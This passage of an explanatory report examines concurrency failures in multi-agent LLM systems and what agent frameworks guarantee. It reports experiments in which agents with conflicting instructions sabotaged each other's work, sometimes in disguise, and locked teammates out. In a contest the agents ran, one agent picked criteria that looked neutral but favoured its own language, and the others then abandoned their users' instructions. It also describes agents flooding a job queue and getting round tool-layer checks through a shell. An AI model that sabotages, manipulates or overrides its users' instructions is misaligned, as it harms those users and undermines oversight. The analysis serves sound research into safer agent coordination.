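times as fast as one. For five agents, the limit is 3.6 when 90% of the work is parallel, 1.7 when half is, and 1.2 when 20% is. Across all team sizes and types of task, the median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent with assigned tasks, and only 0.88 times with self-chosen ones. The typical self-organized team was therefore slower than one agent working alone. It sent more messages, and its agents spent more rounds talking without completing anything.

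One advantage of letting agents choose tasks freely was that fast agents could take over work from slow ones. The slowest agent in a round typically finished 1.42 seconds later than average, compared with 2.64 seconds when tasks were fixed. The comparison is a little unfair to the self-organized teams, because the researchers knew all the dependencies in advance and the time they spent dividing the tasks didn't count.

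### Swarms of up to 80 agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with larger groups of Claude agents. Coordination was easiest where agents hardly depended on each other, as in a search for security flaws, where the others can carry on if one agent misses a flaw. In one such experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects. When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Within the projects' core code, they found about as many per token as agents that each searched an assigned part alone.

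Building a program together was harder. Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they all shared a forum and a repository. The researchers measured what share of pull requests the agents merged, as well as code sharing, which is roughly how much of the files an agent worked on came from other agents.

- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** worked on the same files but merged little. With 80 agents, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them unmerged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.
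- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their pull requests, but the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files.
- **Sonnet 5** shared files and still merged most of its work.

A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents have learned to avoid each other. This prevents textual conflicts, but changes to separate files can still break a program, as the renamed function did in the shop program. There is also no evidence that Sonnet 5's way of working produced a better game. All the games were poor, with confusing interfaces and a pace that didn't suit human players. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

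### Agents that all make the same choice

Agents with the same model, instructions and tools tend to make the same choices, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title. This similarity can also cause deadlock, as it did when the dining philosophers all reached for the fork on the same side.

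Similarity among agents makes collisions more likely than calculations based on random timing predict. The tool layer can easily prevent collisions between branch names by adding each agent's identifier to the name. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude.

Similar choices did more damage in an experiment where agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they quickly wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted only 117 jobs.

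Each agent had a reason to do this, because asking more often improves its chance of getting the next free place. An agent that waited would only have lost its turn. When all the agents do it, the advantage disappears and the system has to handle the extra requests. If the queue kept one request per job and served requests in order of arrival, asking again would gain nothing.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

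In one experiment, Anthropic gave three agents running the same model tasks that could not all succeed. Each had to convert the same Python backend, the server side of an application, to a different language. Each agent had its own machine, but the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes per model and observed each one for four hours.

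Each agent was only following its instructions, but with every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged the others' work, with growing aggression and sometimes in disguise.

Agents can also become suspicious outside staged conflicts. Du and colleagues describe a case from the AI company Prime Intellect in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code, suspected its subagents of interfering, and told its research advisors to read files without changing them. An agent that finds its work altered usually can't tell from the file whether the cause was a stale read, another user's instruction or an attack. A record of who made each change and why would help, as the comments above each edited block helped the agents in STORM.

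The episodes ended in one of four ways:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents refused to take any further part.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on how to end the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some episodes one agent first locked the others out and only later reversed this. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action sooner.

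A truce also didn't always serve the users. In many cases, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code, explained the misunderstanding and asked a human to intervene. In several episodes with Mythos 5, however, they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest application. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust. When Rust won, the other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to the contest. The 98% includes both kinds of truce.

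### Conflicting timing and conflicting goals

Controlling the timing of the agents' actions would not resolve the conflict in this experiment, even though timing can determine which language the backend ends up in, as in a race condition. Three agents can run one after another in six orders. If each does its job fully, the backend ends up in the language of whichever agent goes last, so each language results from two of the six orders. All six results are serializable, but each defeats two of the three instructions.

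To distinguish the two kinds of conflict, one can imagine the agents taking turns and check whether every instruction holds at the end.

| Case | Instructions that hold after taking turns | What conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two deposits to one account | both, in either order | timing |
| Image repair and canary deployment | both, in either order | timing |
| Tabs and spaces in one file | only the later one | goals |
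| Three languages for one backend | only the last one | goals |

When timing is the problem, concurrency control can give every user what they asked for. When the goals conflict, it can only pick a winner, and the choice has nothing to do with merit:

- With a lock, each agent would convert the backend in turn, and the last one would win.
- With version checks, each agent would reread the code and convert it again, possibly forever.
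- With separate copies, there would be three finished backends and no basis for choosing between them.
- Under MTPO, the agent with the highest rank would win because of a number it received at launch.
- A consensus protocol would make every machine agree on a winner, but it wouldn't matter to the protocol which one.

These mechanisms could still keep one working version of the backend in place until someone decides.

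The requests to take both doctors off the hospital rota also conflict, but under the hospital's rule, the second one fails. No such rule existed for the backend, so someone with authority over it would have to choose. That person might find that the users' goals are compatible. If each user only wanted a version in a particular language, for instance, all three versions could run at different addresses. The agents couldn't know this without asking, so an agent that discovers a contrary instruction should stop and report it.

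How often such conflicts occur in practice is unknown. Anthropic set up the clash deliberately, and it says that behavior in real deployments inspired the experiment but not how often that behavior occurs. Contradictory instructions can also be much less obvious. Among the benchmark's flawed tasks, Du and colleagues found two conflicting features for Pillow, an image library. One had to preserve a file's read-only status when saving to a different file, while the other had to make the destination writable by default, so the agents could not both have followed their descriptions, however much they communicated.

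## What agent frameworks guarantee and where the guarantee should be enforced

Software can handle conflicts caused by timing, but conflicts between goals need a decision from someone with authority. Common agent frameworks vary widely in how much of the timing problem they handle, and their guarantees usually cover only part of what agents can change.

### LangGraph, Claude Code and Codex

LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, runs a workflow as a graph of nodes. Each node is a function, which often calls a language model, and all the nodes share a state made up of named keys. According to the database company Aerospike, LangGraph runs in steps. In each step, it chooses the nodes that are due, runs them in parallel and then applies their updates, so no node sees another's update until the next step.

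If two nodes return a value for the same key in the same step, LangGraph stops with an error, as LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE* explains. Developers can avoid the error by supplying a reducer, a function that combines the values. Suppose the two deposits from the first example run in one step. If the nodes return new balances of 130 and 120, LangGraph raises the error, so no update is lost unnoticed. If they return the amounts 30 and 20 and the reducer adds them to the balance, the result is 150. But a reducer that keeps the larger of two balances would give 130 and lose the refund of 20 without an error.

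The rule also permits write skew. If Alice and Bob have separate keys on the hospital rota, two nodes can each read both keys and take a different doctor off call in the same step. LangGraph raises no error because the nodes write to different keys. It also checks only its own state, so it does not detect a conflict when nodes call tools that edit the same file.

Claude Code's agent teams share a list of tasks, and Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a file lock that stops two agents from claiming the same task. Agents also can't claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. The lock doesn't protect the code files. Anthropic warns that "two teammates editing the same file leads to overwrites" and recommends giving each agent its own files. Agent teams are experimental and off by default.

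*Claude Code Agent Teams Explained*, a guide on the website of Anthropic's competitor Kimi, describes a stronger guarantee, that an agent writing to a file locks the other agents out of it. Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe such a lock. A developer who relied on the guide might let two agents edit the same file and lose work.

OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends parallel agents in Codex mainly for read-heavy work, such as exploring code or sorting bug reports. It advises more care when several agents edit code at once, because their edits can conflict, but it describes no mechanism for detecting conflicts.

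Protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other leave preventing conflicting writes to the programs at either end. In their 2025 versions, MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a Google protocol for passing tasks between agents, defined no locks, version checks or transactions for shared data. MCP lets developers label a tool as read-only or idempotent, but the label is only a hint. It also lets a client ask to be notified when a resource changes, which could reveal a stale read, but the server doesn't have to reject a write based on a stale read. A2A gives each task an identifier and a status, but two agents with different tasks can still change the same database row.

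| System | Conflict detected | Isolation promised | Undo offered | Failure visible or silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | two updates to one key in one step | nodes see no updates from the current step | return to a saved state of the graph | visible, unless a reducer drops a value |
| Claude Code agent teams | two claims on one task, but not two edits to one file | separate contexts, but shared files | rewinding does not restore teammates | overwrites are silent |
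| Codex subagents | none described | none described | none described | not specified |
| MCP and A2A | none | none | none | depends on the tool or agent |

The four frameworks are weakest on undo. LangGraph can resume from a saved state, but that restores the graph's keys and doesn't recall an email that a node has sent. None of the four offers anything like a saga's compensating actions.

### The case that team failures are concurrency failures

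Yang and colleagues argue in a 2026 position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML that frameworks assign roles and pass messages without defining what happens when agents' steps overlap. They think this omission explains many of the failures that others attribute to poor communication.

Besides stale reads and lost updates, they describe two faults that look like ordinary misunderstandings, although no agent has said anything false or unclear. In a stale correction, agent A announces a plan and agent B sends a correction, but agent C starts work on the original plan before the correction arrives. The other fault occurs in games such as Minecraft, where agents both talk and change the world. An agent may act on a message about something that another agent has already changed.

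Yang and colleagues also observe that several successful systems already control concurrency without calling it that. CAID's worktrees are a form of optimistic isolation. CodeR, which fixes reported software bugs, uses a task graph to order dependent work. It resolved 22% of issues with the graph and 10% without it. MegaAgent, which runs groups of agents in parallel, took 800 seconds for a job that took 4,505 seconds without parallel groups.

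These two results provide little evidence about races. Removing CodeR's task graph removes the plan as well as the order, so the agents may have done worse simply because they had no plan. MegaAgent's result is about speed, and a fast team can still overwrite its own files.

The paper's main evidence is failure rates from two earlier studies. It attributes 36.9% of failures in one study to misalignment between agents, and cites rates of 37.2% for premature submission and 29.9% for consensus failure in the other. It traces all three to concurrency. A useful way to test that claim is to ask whether each kind of failure would disappear if the agents took turns.

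### Misalignment in the MAST study

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures in runs from seven agent frameworks into 14 types, a scheme called MAST. Misalignment between agents made up 32.3% of failures across all 1,642 runs and 36.9% in a subset of 210 runs.

The category has six types: restarting a conversation, failing to ask for clarification, drifting from the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, and acting against one's own reasoning. Most of these would still occur if the agents took turns. An agent can fail to ask for clarification regardless of timing, and acting against one's own reasoning involves only one agent. Ignoring another agent's input could be a stale read if the input arrived during inference, but the label also covers an agent that had the input in its context and disregarded it. *ToMAS* (2026) interprets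 the whole category as a failure to keep track of what other agents know and intend.

MAST may also have missed races. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that MAST's focus on conversation leaves out effects on the outside world and the recovery of committed changes. If one agent overwrote another's file, the annotators would have had to record it as something else, perhaps as inadequate checking. The 36.9% therefore can't be used to estimate how common stale reads are, even as an upper or lower bound.

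### Premature answers and disagreement in Silo-Bench

The other two figures come from *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the position paper. It divided the data for each problem among 2 to 100 agents, which had to exchange information until every agent could submit the correct answer. The 30 problems ranged from finding the largest number in a divided list to sorting the whole list. The agents ran on three open-weight models and communicated by direct messages, by broadcasts or through shared files.

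The agents worked in rounds. Whatever an agent sent in one round reached the others at the start of the next, and the input data never changed. A run counted as a success only if all the agents were right.

Premature submission means that an agent answers before it has heard from enough of the others. In one run with 100 agents, agent 77 submitted 208 after contacting only 28 of them, when the correct answer was 114. Yang and colleagues attribute premature submission to a missing barrier, a point that no agent may pass until all have reached it. That description is fair, and a tool layer could easily refuse an answer until every agent's data had arrived. But none of the values agent 77 had read were out of date. It concluded too early that it had enough data, as in the CALM theorem's cases where an agent has to know that nothing more is coming.

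Serializability is the wrong standard for these tasks because the agents need to see each other's partial work. Isolation would make matters worse, because if each agent ran from start to finish before the next one began, the first would have to answer with only its own share of the data.

Consensus failure means agents submitted different answers. Yang and colleagues attribute it to conflicting states, but agents can disagree without any race. If each of 100 agents independently has a 99% chance of being right, all 100 are right in only 37% of runs. Premature submissions often contributed too, since they occurred in 67 of the 90 runs with a consensus failure.

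That overlap also affects the position paper's figure of 67.1% for the share of Silo-Bench's failures it attributes to barriers and conflicting states. The paper adds 37.2% and 29.9%, but both are shares of all 301 runs analysed, including 153 successes, and the sum counts 67 runs twice. At least one of the two problems occurred in 135 runs, which is 45% of all runs, or 91% of the failed ones. The 67.1% figure therefore understates how common these problems were among failures, and the weakness in the paper's argument is that it calls them concurrency failures.

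Comparing the three ways of communicating gives a rough test of whether overwriting caused most failures. Only the shared files let one agent overwrite another, because a later write to a file replaces the earlier one. If overwriting caused most failures, the agents should have done much better with messages than with shared files.

| Model | Direct messages | Broadcasts | Shared files |
|---|---|---|---|
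| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 38.9% | 40.4% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 14.4% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 10.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |

The percentages are average success rates. DeepSeek did somewhat worse with files, and lost updates may have contributed, although nobody counted them. For the other two models, the success rate with files fell between the rates for the two kinds of message. Most failures must have had another cause. Liu and colleagues identify one in *Silo-Bench*, where agents often gathered the information they needed but failed to combine it. In 86 runs, an agent had all the data and still calculated the wrong answer.

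Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share changeable data and accept that systems with separate inputs may suffer more from poor reasoning or communication. Silo-Bench gives every agent separate inputs, so by their description it is a poor test of the claim.

The experiments on live systems are better evidence. Most of Lyu and colleagues' trials failed without coordination, and taking turns would have avoided nearly all the damage, but those tasks were designed to create conflicts. Mediratta and colleagues' coding agents often failed even when they took turns, which a race can't explain. So races can ruin shared work, but it is unknown how many everyday failures they cause.

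Yang and colleagues propose benchmarks that vary how often agents compete for the same data. The simplest version would run the same tasks concurrently and in sequence, then compare the failures. Asking a model afterwards why a run failed is less reliable. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for agent teams, found that language-model judges disagreed about why the same runs had failed.

### Better models, better plans or fewer agents

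Yang and colleagues argue against relying on more capable models to sort out conflicts by themselves. They say that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is, and that negotiation in ordinary language is expensive and hard to audit. They are right about the number of conflicts, but agents can often fix a conflict before it causes a failure. CoAgent's agents repaired most of theirs, and GPT-5.5 lost far less than GPT-5 did when two agents shared a programming task. Even a better model has to learn of a conflict before it can repair it, though, and its own reads may not reveal one. On the Kubernetes cluster, every value that the canary agent read before it created its deployment was correct at the time.

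Faster models would help reduce conflicts, because an agent that finishes sooner leaves less time for others to change the data it has read. However, developers may use the extra speed to give agents longer tasks, which could offset this benefit.

Another reply is that the main problem is planning. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that failures in two hand-built systems, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, clustered in the early steps, where a central orchestrator divides and assigns the work, and a lock would not fix a badly divided task. But one failure can have several interacting causes, as *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out, so poor planning and bad timing may both contribute. Good planning also prevents many races, and UT Austin's slides advise starting only tasks that don't depend on unfinished ones. Yang and colleagues object that such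 planning fails when the work is new or closely connected. The overlap that Liu and colleagues measured in STORM supports this objection, since a manager there tried to keep the files apart.

The simplest alternative is to use one agent. *ToMAS* reviews comparisons in which simpler methods, such as best-of-N sampling (keeping the best of several independent attempts by a model), generally beat teams of agents at equal cost. A single agent can't race with a teammate, and it is often the right choice for one well-defined task. But an organization usually can't limit its repository or customer database to one agent, because different employees start their own agents, and people and other programs also change the data.

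Yang and colleagues think that existing database techniques don't transfer directly to agents, because agents are unpredictable and their inference costs so much more than a database operation. Khan's tests suggest a narrower gap, since PostgreSQL's checks worked as well as those of S-Bus once PostgreSQL had a record of reads. Besides the existing checks, agents need that record and a way to handle conflicts that wastes less inference than starting again. Yang and colleagues suggest interrupting an agent as soon as one of its reads becomes outdated. If that happens one minute into a five-minute task, the system avoids four minutes of useless inference.

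### Prompts, tool layers and storage systems

Developers can put a rule in the agents' instructions, in the tool layer or in the system that stores the data. These three places differ in what they can detect and stop.

| Place | What it can see | What it can refuse | How an agent gets round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | what is in the agent's context | nothing | by forgetting or misjudging the rule |
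| Tool layer | calls that pass through it, including reads | any of those calls | through a shell or another program |
| Storage system | every write, and reads made through it | writes that break its rules | only with permission to change the rules |

A prompt is easy to write and can express rules that are hard to program, such as "ask before changing an interface that others use". But Yang and colleagues call its guarantees "limited and brittle", and even an agent that follows its prompt can't make a check and a write atomic. Measurements also support using software enforcement. In TraceFix's runs with GPT-5 mini, agents that had only instructions got stuck more than twice as often as agents that also had their operations checked by software.

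The tool layer can refuse a call, and it is the only one of the three that can record everything an agent has read across files, databases and outside services. Its weakness is the general shell. Suppose an account holds 100 and the tool layer keeps its own version number for the account, currently 7.

1. The payments agent reads the balance through the tool layer: 100 at version 7.
2. The refunds agent uses a shell command to set the balance to 120 directly in the database. The tool layer doesn't notice, so its number stays at 7.
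3. The payments agent writes 130 and expects version 7. The tool layer finds 7 and accepts the write.

The refund is lost although every call through the tool layer passed its check. If the database itself raised the version number at every change, step 3 would fail, but a later shell command that ignores version numbers could still overwrite the payments agent's work. To prevent this, the database administrator can withdraw the agents' permission to update the table directly and let them change it only through a stored procedure, a small program inside the database that compares the version and writes in one step. A shell command then has to pass the same check.

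Tools that only record claims are easier to bypass. Agent Fridge, a small open-source program, lets coding agents reserve files before editing them. It refuses a reservation that could overlap with another, and reservations expire if an agent crashes. But an agent that never requests a reservation can still edit the files.

Claude Code's hooks are programs that run at set moments. According to Anthropic, a hook can block an agent from marking a task as complete, for example if the tests fail. But the agent has already changed the files by then. If it has overwritten a teammate's work and the remaining tests pass, the hook does not detect the loss.

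Ordinary file systems can't enforce this guarantee, because they accept any write from a program with the right permissions and don't compare versions. For code, the shared Git branch is a better place to enforce it. A Git server normally refuses a push that doesn't build on the branch's latest commit. If the server also forbids forced pushes and requires the combined code to pass its tests, agents can use a shell freely in their own copies, because their changes are checked when they push.

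The storage system has no record that an agent reasoned for five minutes from a value it read in an earlier transaction, or that a file and a supplier's website also influenced the decision. The tool layer can supply a list of what the agent read, and the storage system can then compare versions and write in one atomic step. For an email or a payment to another company, the developer may not control any storage system. In that case, the tool layer should hold the only password, so that an agent can't send either one from a shell.

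Someone also has to decide where a transaction begins and ends. If agents mark the boundaries themselves, they may fail to close a transaction or may leave out steps that belong in it. If the tool layer infers the boundaries, it may treat each call as a separate transaction, which is what caused the error with the two deposits. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built around agents and code, lists transactions on shared program state as an open problem.

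Until frameworks solve this, many losses will go unnoticed. *MAESTRO* found that faulty runs often finish without any clear error. Developers' accounts of vanished changes, such as Meiklejohn's overwritten database migration, show that such losses happen but not how often, since people report only the cases they notice. Yang and colleagues suggest borrowing programs that check databases from the outside by searching a log of reads and writes for results that the promised isolation level doesn't allow. Applied to agents, such a program would find lost updates only after they happened, but it could count them.
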